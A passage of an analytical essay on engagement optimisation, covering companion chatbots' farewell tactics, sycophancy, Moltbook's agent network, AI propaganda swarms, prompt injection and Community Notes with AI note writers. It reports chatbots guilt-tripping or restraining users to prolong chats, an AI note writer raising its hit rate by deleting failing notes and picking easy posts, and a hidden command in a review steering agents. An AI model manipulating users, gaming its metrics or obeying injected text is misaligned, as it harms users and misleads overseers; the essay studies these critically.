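|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it wants to tell them one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
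| Describes grabbing their arm to stop them | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it exists only for them and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint of something left unsaid was by far the most effective, and it worked by making people curious. In a second experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. Expecting to enjoy the conversation more did not explain why people stayed in either experiment. About three-quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

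Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm, 70 for the needy one, 46 for a plain goodbye and 43 for the hint. The difference between the last two is not reliable. A company that kept whatever lengthened conversations and dropped whatever drove users away could therefore end up using the hint without anyone choosing to manipulate people. However, each person reacted to a single fictional exchange, and users might tire of repeated hints.

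### Can a chatbot use outrage too?

In the farewell experiment, people said they would abandon a chatbot that tried to restrain them, which gives the blog's hypothesis some support. But anger made people send more messages, apparently because they wrote back to object, though it did not make them stay longer. So provoking someone in private can get a response, but it probably won't create a lasting relationship.

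A chatbot can also agree with a person who is already angry at someone else. If a woman complains about a colleague and the chatbot says he treated her disgracefully, the reply gives her both agreement and outrage. OpenAI admitted that its update was "fueling anger", which suggests that this happens. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The important difference between a feed and a chatbot may be the target of the anger, since a feed can profit from making its users furious with one another.

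None of these studies compares groups and individuals directly. A proper test would give people calm, angry and agreeable replies, both in a group and in private, and record how often they came back over several weeks.

### What the companies gain

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said it looked at whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent when someone gets a quick answer and leaves, but optimising for them can also reward sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

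OpenAI announced its first advertising tests in January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for adverts in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Outsiders can't check either promise without seeing how OpenAI trains and selects its models. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has resisted adverts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*.

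More than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT by October, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, but in August adverts brought in only about 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. The adverts appear mainly when someone seems ready to buy, so a question about running shoes may be worth more to the company than an hour of talk about a divorce. OpenAI therefore has less reason than a social media company to prolong every session, but more reason to become the place where people ask what to buy. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Depending on what that means, adverts could become harder to keep separate from answers.

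Makers of companion apps have a more direct interest in long conversations. Most of the apps in the farewell study sell subscriptions or extras, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also show adverts. Subscriptions don't remove the incentive, because a lonely customer who stops visiting will probably stop paying.

### Feeling cared for and being helped

Chatbots do help people. OpenAI gives the examples of rehearsing a difficult conversation with a boss and preparing questions for a doctor about test results. In earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. Loneliness is a feeling, so a chatbot that relieves it has met a real need, whether or not the chatbot cares. It is harder to tell whether the relief lasts and whether it leaves people with more or less energy for their friends.

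For most other needs, feeling helped isn't enough. A real traveller who believed the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' booking task might rate it highly and then find out at the airport that they had no ticket.

Support can also be what someone needs. A person who has finally decided to leave a violent partner may be right, and a chatbot that looked for the partner's side of the story would do harm. Agreement is sycophantic when the chatbot would have agreed whatever the user had done.

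The other person in a quarrel has needs too, but does not rate the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the imagined disputes to write to the person they had wronged. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after a supportive one.

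## What changes when AI agents post, vote and read?

With AI agents, someone can test many more versions of a post before publishing one, and can easily fake the replies and votes that ranking systems count. Fake reactions are probably the bigger problem, because testing more versions soon brings smaller gains, while ten times as many fake votes count for ten times as much.

An earlier example treated the appeal of each version of a story as a random number between 0 and 1, so that the best of *n* versions has an average appeal of *n*/(*n* + 1). Suppose each version also costs the writer an amount *c*, measured on the same scale. The writer then does best with

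*n* = 1/√*c* − 1

If each version costs 0.01 to make, the writer should try nine, and the best will have an average appeal of 0.9. If agents cut that cost a hundredfold, the writer should try 99, but the average appeal of the best version rises only to 0.99.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who see a post reply to it. If ten of the first 100 accounts to see it belong to agents that always reply, the platform measures a reply rate of 10.9 per cent. A ranking system like X's, which relies heavily on early responses to a new post, would then show it to more people. If those people didn't reply, the post's score would fall, but they would already have seen it. Some might also add real replies by joining an argument that the agents had started.

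Platforms can give less weight to accounts they don't trust, but this becomes harder if an agent can chat about gardening for months before it joins an argument. Such ordinary behaviour also makes it hard for outsiders to count the agents on a site meant for people. On Moltbook, a social network meant for agents, researchers have had trouble identifying the people.

### A social network for agents

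Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It looks like Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and votes, but only AI agents are supposed to take part, while people watch. Most of the agents use OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal assistant on one's own computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins when its owner installs Moltbook's instructions, which tell the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it. The agent looks at the feed and may comment on a post or write one of its own.

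Within days, a few accounts had nearly all the attention. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, analysed 20,040 posts from the first 12 days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all accounts have the same amount, to almost 1, when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes.

Upvotes were as unequal as if 8 accounts in every 1,000 had shared them all equally and the rest had none, which is a Gini coefficient of 0.992. Posts were less concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.6, as if 400 accounts in every 1,000 had written them all in equal numbers. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites another early count, in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Accounts that joined early had far more upvotes than later ones,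 partly because they had more time to collect them.

Agents rarely replied to accounts that commented on their posts. Researchers measure this with reciprocity, the share of account-to-account links that go both ways.

| Study | Period | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | First 12 days | About 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | First 40 days | 3.3% |

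The figures differ partly because the researchers collected data from different parts of the site. For example, Price and colleagues could see comments on posts but not replies to those comments. All three figures are below the 22 per cent that an earlier study found for follows on Twitter and the 30 to 60 per cent common in other online communities. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, also found that 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply and that about a third of all messages were exact duplicates.

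### Comments that don't show interest

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Half of the posts that received a comment got their first one within 55 seconds, and fewer than one author in ten ever commented under their own post. When the researchers used a language model to check whether comments supported, disputed or rephrased the posts they answered, 64.6 per cent did none of these.

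Votes on Moltbook were no more informative. A post's length barely correlated with its upvotes (0.063), and 97.3 per cent of comments got no upvotes. One post had 99,463 comments, by Moltbook's own count, but only two upvotes. The account with the most karma, the site's measure of reputation, had 235,000 points but had written only four posts.

The checklist largely explains this. It included commenting as a step but at first left out upvoting. Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents mostly ignored this advice until upvoting became a step in the checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved. A system that ranked posts by these comments would have been measuring how Moltbook had written its instructions.

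Moltbook is unusual, and most of its agents had no goal beyond taking part. An agent with a product to sell might choose its comments more carefully. But the site shows that agents can produce huge amounts of engagement with no interest behind it, even when nobody is trying to fake it.

### How many of the agents were people?

The most famous posts on Moltbook announced a crustacean-themed religion, claimed consciousness or called for the end of humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to test whether agents had come up with these themes themselves. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it by hand will make those intervals less regular. Li measured this irregularity for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap.

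By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the accounts seemed to run on their own (a score below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent showed signs of human influence (above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six themes that had spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

However, irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of their study. One had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. These agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The figure of 54.8 per cent may well be too high, although the two analyses aren't quite comparable because Li used only posts and Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments.

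Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the site came back. But every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the early return of these accounts shows that their owners were paying attention, not that they wrote the posts.

The evidence about ownership is firmer. The security company Wiz discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. The security hole that exposed this also let people post as any agent. Li found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of all comments in his data, with less than a second between their actions. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5 per cent.

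Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, for an undisclosed sum (Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* has the company's statement). The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that users could keep using the site for the time being. Agents were still posting in May. Meta seems to have been interested in Moltbook's directory of agents, which Meta executive Vishal Shah described as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". TechRadar's *Meta snaps up AI agent social network Moltbook* found it unclear how Meta would use any of this in its other products.

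A reliable registry would help against fake engagement, because a platform could count 88 agents with one owner as one voter. But the registry would not show whether the owner or the agent had written a post. The purchase also presumably gave Meta control of the checklist that the agents fetch every half hour, and so a good deal of control over what they do.

### Negative posts and neutral replies

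Negative posts drew the most comments on Moltbook, much as they often do among people. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) used software to label almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from late January to early May as negative, neutral or positive.

| Tone of original message | Average comments per post | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
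|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.54 | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Neutral | 0.43 | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Positive | 0.38 | 11% | 44% | 45% |

The last three columns also include replies to comments. Negative posts got 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. They made up 8 per cent of posts and got 24 per cent of the comments.

In a study by Ben Chaabane and colleagues, negativity spread from agents' messages to the replies, though not strongly enough to dominate. Of the replies to negative messages, 30 per cent were negative, compared with about 20 per cent when the researchers shuffled the replies at random. They found no sign that a negative day made the next day's comments worse. They conclude that agents mostly neutralise negativity, since more than half of the replies to negative messages were neutral, but the same is true of replies to neutral messages and of comments in general.

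The 3.6-fold difference should be treated with some caution. The archive used here has 1.5 million comments from 100 days, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million in 40 days, so the archive must be missing most comments. Longer posts also got far more comments on Moltbook, and negative posts may have been longer. "Negative" is also broader than "outraged", since it includes posts such as a complaint about a software fault.

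Political propaganda on Moltbook drew only slightly more comments than other posts. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find posts that were both political and propagandistic, and had experts check a sample. These made up 1 per cent of all posts and 42 per cent of political posts. They drew about eight comments each, compared with seven for posts that were neither political nor propagandistic, and 69 per cent of those eight or so comments had nothing to do with politics or propaganda. Ten of the more than 93,000 accounts wrote almost a quarter of the propaganda.

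For an optimisation loop to form, agents would also have to write more of what got a response. People do this, as the research on outrage and likes showed. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that Moltbook's agents didn't change what they wrote in response to the community's feedback. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work that found agents did shift towards whatever got upvotes, so the matter isn't settled. Either way, an owner could create the loop on purpose by telling an agent to study its most popular posts or by training a model on the audience's approval.

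### A simulated network with its ranking removed

We can't tell from Moltbook what causes its inequality, because nobody can rerun it under different rules. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network that they could rerun. GPT-4o-mini played all 500 users, who were based on Americans who had answered a national election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost someone else's post or follow another account.

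Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers. The standard version therefore had a simple form of engagement ranking, although the paper's conclusion describes it as having no recommendation algorithm.

The network developed three familiar problems. About 92 per cent of follows linked users on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90 per cent of the reposts. Users who were more partisan also had slightly more followers, but the average correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was practically zero.

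Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes.

| Change | Main result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts | Follower Gini fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | Followers of the top account fell from 203 to 132; political sorting didn't change |
| Show more posts from the other party | Almost no effect |
| Favour posts that software rated as empathetic and well reasoned | Partisan users lost influence and same-side follows fell to about 87%, but attention became slightly more concentrated |
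| Hide follower and repost counts | Users followed and reposted more; little else changed |
| Hide biographies | Almost no effect |

The first change matters most for the argument about ranking because only it removed engagement entirely from the choice of posts. Attention was still unequal afterwards. Larooij and Törnberg think reposts explain this. When a user reposts an account, the user's followers see it, some follow it too, and the account then gets more reposts. If people mostly repost what provokes them, provocative accounts will gain followers without help from a ranking system.

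Ranking was still responsible for much of the concentration of followers, however. The most popular account had 203 followers with ranking and 56 without it. The experiment on X suggested that ranking also influences whom people follow, so a company that stopped ranking by engagement would still have the network that ranking had helped to build.

Larooij and Törnberg's results don't establish the most that changes like their six could achieve. They treat the results as an upper limit because they consider the six changes more extreme than any company would accept, but the changes to the feed affected only the five posts from strangers, which were half of what each user saw.

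### How far can models stand in for people?

Every user in that simulation was a language model given a description of a person, including their party. The simulated users may have split into political camps partly because the model's training texts describe Democrats and Republicans as doing so. Two other models gave similar results, but they probably learned from similar texts. Simulated users also tend to be more toxic than the people they imitate.

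Without such instructions, models can err towards neutrality. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) asked simulated people to discuss eight claims, some true, some false and some disputed. When the agents chose their own starting opinions in a pilot, they all hedged, and every opinion scored exactly 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers had to assign attitudes to get any disagreement.

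Nasim and Fay then had two campaigners, also language models, send messages for and against each claim. They compared the results with those from identical populations that received no messages. Opinions drifted in those populations too, and on some claims the drift accounted for a good part of the campaigns' apparent success. The agents also became more alike over time, with or without campaigning. Studies of real discussions have found that people converge less than models playing them do. Without this kind of comparison, researchers could mistake a model's tendencies for the effect of a new feed.

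Some simulations do match human behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users read real posts from X over 20 rounds. The researchers, whose listed affiliations include Meta, tried three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Adding more news to the feed raised engagement, as it had in a comparable study of people, and the increases were similar after adjusting for how much news each study had added. This supports the simulation's result for adding news, but the researchers didn't report a similar check for the other two methods, so those results may not match human behaviour.

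Simulations are therefore most useful for finding ideas worth testing on people. Larooij and Törnberg call their own results a starting point. Their finding that attention can become unequal without ranking is fairly safe, because simpler models without language produce it too. Their finding that extreme users gain influence is less certain, because it depends on how GPT-4o-mini simulates partisans' behaviour.

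### Coordinated swarms

In 2026, researchers warned in *Science* that political groups could use swarms of AI agents to make a fringe view appear to have wide support. Large numbers of agents would keep up separate identities, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. Swarms might be harder to detect than older bots, which tended to repeat one message, and might not need the large staff that campaigns run by people do.

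A swarm could influence people without winning arguments, because people learn what is normal from the posts around them, as the outrage experiments showed. If half the commenters on a town's page were agents complaining about the same group of newcomers, residents might conclude that most of their neighbours felt that way. Some might then start complaining too, and others might stop disagreeing in public.

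Parts of this have already happened. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments were closely coordinated. A minority of the accounts that posted propaganda repeated the same story with small variations, within one community or across several. In experiments, individual models have changed people's political opinions.

But those cases fall well short of what the researchers feared. The busiest accounts on Moltbook were so crude that the site could cut them back almost completely, and much of the material there was copied word for word. The people whose political opinions changed were paid to talk to a chatbot. The idea that a disguised swarm could adapt to a real public for months and change an election is a projection from these cases. It is reasonable to prepare for one because a successful swarm would be hard to detect, but this also makes the lack of confirmed cases weak evidence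 either way.

In Nasim and Fay's simulation, the campaigners didn't always argue for their assigned side, especially when it conflicted with established evidence. This obstacle may only inconvenience someone running a real campaign, who could pick a more obedient model or retrain one. In the simulation, the best time to send messages depended on when the opponent sent theirs, and no pair of schedules was stable because one side could always do better by switching. Two rival swarms might therefore keep adjusting to each other, as the columnist and the feed did in an earlier example.

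### Agents that read for people

A person could also have an agent read the feed and pass on what matters. If a school is about to close, the agent might skip fifty angry posts and report the date of the public meeting. It would meet Herbert Simon's test of taking in more information than it puts out. It also lacks two of the reasons people share outrage, which are to impress friends and to vent anger.

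Some evidence suggests that models are harder to provoke. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified links between comments and posts on Moltbook, and only 0.01 per cent were outright disagreement. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, opinions moved towards the evidence more reliably than towards the view a campaigner was promoting. A model like that would be a useful reader provided it is right about the evidence, but if it has learned something false, it may resist correction just as firmly.

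Agents on Moltbook commented more on negative posts than on other posts, so a calm reply doesn't mean that they choose calm material. An agent that infers its owner's interests from past clicks will also repeat the feed's mistake of treating what holds the owner's attention as what the owner wants.

Agents also seem to give too much weight to a post's position, its length and its author's follower count. In the simulation with verified news, moving news to the top of the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name. Larooij and Törnberg's agents often gave follower counts as a reason for following someone. Li reports that on Moltbook, 84.8 per cent of posts with at least 500 words got a comment or a vote, compared with 16.6 per cent of those with ten words or fewer, and that posts that followed the site's own checklist of suggestions drew 4.9 times as much engagement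 as the rest. None of these studies tested agents that were choosing posts for a real person, and Moltbook's agents may have been responding to the checklist more than to the text.

If personal agents turn out to share these habits, people who want attention will cater to them. They could pad their posts, buy followers or pay for a place near the top. Fake followers would then both raise a post in the ranking and make agents more likely to pass it on.

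Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in ordinary text in the hope that a language model will obey it. For example, a restaurant review might tell any AI agent that reads it to recommend the restaurant to the agent's owner. A person would probably ignore this, but an agent might do it. An early analysis cited by Li found such commands in 2.6 per cent of the content on Moltbook, though this figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked. An agent that can only summarise posts could be tricked into writing a bad summary, but one with access to its owner's files and messages, as OpenClaw agents often have, could do much more damage.

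This problem is worse when many people's agents run on the same model. A headline that enrages one reader may bore the next, so provoking a whole town usually takes several. But a sentence that manipulates one agent will probably manipulate nearly all the others running on that model. Using different models would help, as long as they don't share the same weakness.

On a busy day, a feed might rank the woman's request for a lift to hospital below an argument about parking. A neighbour's agent could still find it, even if nobody had liked it or replied, and ask him whether he was free on Tuesday morning. But once people knew that agents looked for such requests, a scammer could write one just like hers.

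## Can the loop reward something other than engagement?

X already runs a loop that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. In its Community Notes feature, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Choosing content by this kind of agreement, instead of by total engagement, is called bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems for notes. Researchers have also tried reranking whole feeds to favour bridging posts, with small effects so far.

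### How bridging works

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, 84 per cent of a note's ratings had to be "helpful", a rule that coordinated groups could abuse. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

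A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful
- *i*ᵤ, how lenient this rater is
- *i*ₙ, how helpful people find this note beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, which is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides

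The software searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings so far. X shows a note if the note's own term, *i*ₙ, is high enough. The software infers contributors' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without being given any information about their politics. In practice, these viewpoints closely match left and right.

In an invented example, 80 left-leaning people (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning people (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. The general tendency μ is 0.5 and everyone is equally lenient.

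| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 15% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 79% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note's own term (*i*ₙ) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Note A wins a simple vote because most of the raters lean left, but the formula attributes most of that support to viewpoint. For a left-leaning rater, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.05 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.95, and only 0.05 of that belongs to the note itself. Note B gets no support from viewpoint, so its own term is four times as high. With a cut-off anywhere between the two notes' own terms, X would show only B.

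The software also pulls every note's term towards zero, more strongly when the note has few ratings. In a simplified version, B's term might be 0.2 × *n*/(*n* + 10) after *n* ratings, which is 0.1 after ten ratings and about 0.18 after 100. This protects readers from notes that a handful of people happened to like, but it also favours notes that arrive early and collect more ratings.

Bridging makes it hard for one side to push a note through, but it also lets either side block one easily. If only 15 per cent of the 20 right-leaning raters called note B helpful, its term would fall from 0.2 to −0.075, although 59 per cent of all raters would still like it. The formula counts a rejection the same way whether people reject the note because it is wrong or because it embarrasses their side. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which a small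 fraction of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. It also reports that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarising subjects, such as national elections.

Agreement is only a proxy for truth, but a fairly good one. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, notes chosen by bridging made people less likely to believe misleading claims, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. People who saw the notes on Twitter were also less likely to share the posts they were attached to.

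### Late notes and missing notes

Most proposed notes never appear. The review cites a finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never had a note rated helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that, among about 30,000 notes on health posts, 87.9 per cent never gathered enough votes for a verdict either way.

The notes that do appear take hours. On the health posts, the median time from post to first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that the median time from writing a note to its being rated helpful was 6.2 hours. The average was 21.7 hours because some notes waited much longer than most.

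Speed still seems to be a problem in the most recent data. Many users now ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok about, using Community Notes data released in October 2026. Someone had written a note on 4,565 of these posts, but only 968 ever displayed one. The first displayed note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7 per cent of the 968 posts already displayed a note when that question was asked.

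These delays make notes much less effective. One study found that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note was attached. If a note appeared when a post had received half the reposts it would otherwise get, it would therefore prevent about 23 per cent of the total. But according to the review, only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes are attached by the time a post reaches its half-life.

Some notes also disappear after X has shown them, because later ratings change the result. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes about politics and health were more likely to do so. Some of these removals may have corrected mistakes. Others may have happened because supporters of the post's author rated the note later than everyone else.

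### Notes written by AI agents

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI agents that propose Community Notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. The busiest agent is X's own, built by Miller, Baxter and colleagues. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports the agent's share of the system in June 2026.

| | Share due to X's AI writer |
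|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown to the public | 52% |
| Views of those notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

They also report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. These are X's figures about its own product, but it publishes the ratings, so outsiders can check many of them.

The agent runs an optimisation loop with bridging as its target. It uses two versions of Grok, one of which X trained on data about which notes people found helpful. Each version drafts up to three notes, and a separate model picks the draft that raters seem most likely to accept. Other models then check the draft, partly by comparing screenshots of the post with those of the sources. After submitting a note, the agent checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

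X also rewards every AI writer with a larger daily quota of notes for a higher hit rate. The hit rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500.

An agent can raise this score without writing better notes. Suppose 100 of its notes count towards the total, of which 15 are rated helpful and eight unhelpful, giving a hit rate of 7 per cent. If the agent deletes the eight bad notes before the verdict, they stay in the total but are no longer subtracted from the helpful ones, and the hit rate rises to 15 per cent. X has reason to allow this because deleting bad notes helps raters, but it means that agents are rewarded partly for spotting their failures early.

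An agent can also do better by choosing easier posts. X's agent uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note, and ignores the rest. This filter passed only 17.1 per cent of the largest pool of posts that X offers to AI writers. The full pool contained 73.4 per cent of the posts that received a helpful note from a human, and the filtered pool contained 55.8 per cent, so the agent skipped some posts that people managed to correct. An agent that pursues agreement will tend to neglect falsehoods that one side wants to believe, which may be the ones that most need correcting.

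Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, not by an independent test of accuracy. They report that humans proposed no note on 42 per cent of the posts that had a helpful note, and infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be right, but some people may never have noticed those posts, or may have stopped writing notes because the agent usually wrote one first.

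The best independent test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In a statistical model of 108,169 ratings, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI's notes as better received across the political spectrum. That is true of the averages, but a bridging system gives little weight to extra support that comes mainly from one side and the centre.

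X showed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. At the time, X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 to 0.18).

Human attention may limit how far this approach can grow. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes submitted rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent, which implies that total ratings grew by only about 3 per cent. Agents can write as many notes as X allows, but the same volunteers have to read them. By Herbert Simon's test, an agent helps these volunteers if it discards its weak drafts and makes their work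 harder if it submits everything.

### Five other ways to rank a feed

Community Notes applies bridging only to notes, and the platform still ranks posts by engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested new ways of ranking posts. They held a competition, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. A browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election.

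| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No clear effect |
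| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | No clear effect |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

The main sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their usual feeds. Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points.

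The researchers compare 1.5 points with a long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so the effect equals reversing two and a half years of it. The effect is so small that nobody would notice it in one person. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, which makes a single result at the usual 5 per cent level less impressive. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out differed between the rankings. The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. It also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

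A platform might achieve more than the extension did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also couldn't change what anyone else wrote. If a whole platform adopted one of these rankings, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write the kind of post it favours.

Writers would also have a reason to fake whatever quality the platform rewarded. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward comments that software rated as nuanced, but dropped this measure when they found that it mostly detected length. Using it would have encouraged people to write longer comments. Similarly, if a platform rewarded compassion, writers could learn to open each attack by expressing sympathy for its target. Add News would be harder to game through wording, but publishers would fight over who belonged on the list of credible sources, and whoever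 kept the list would have considerable power.

### Letting users or communities set the target

Another approach is to let users choose which values their feed favours. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a feed ranked by the 19 basic values in Schwartz's scheme. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives every value a weight between −1 and 1. Each value's score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added to give the post's overall score.

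Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and dominance −1. A nurse's post thanking her colleagues might score 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, for a total of 6. A businessman's boast might score 6 for achievement and 4 for dominance, for a total of −1. If the user instead gave dominance a weight of 1 and caring 0, the boast would score higher.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from posts in their own X feeds. One feed followed X's ranking, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's top values first. People picked out the second feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each person saw feeds for only four of their top values. Everyone who saw a feed ranked by care for nature recognised it, but only 47 per cent of those who saw one ranked by avoiding upsetting others did. In the second experiment,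 250 people set their own weights with sliders, and the feeds became harder to recognise as people adjusted more values at once.

These experiments show that a ranking can follow a user's instructions closely enough for the user to notice, but not that people are better off with it or would keep adjusting 19 sliders after the first week. Writers could also game the scores by adding a few caring words.

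A more ambitious proposal would give communities a say as well. Each post would carry a label showing where it stands in the reader's communities, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". The software would pair a divisive post with posts from the other side, which answers the complaint that bridging buries legitimate disagreement. For each community, a post's score would be

interest × the larger of (bridging strength, divisive strength)

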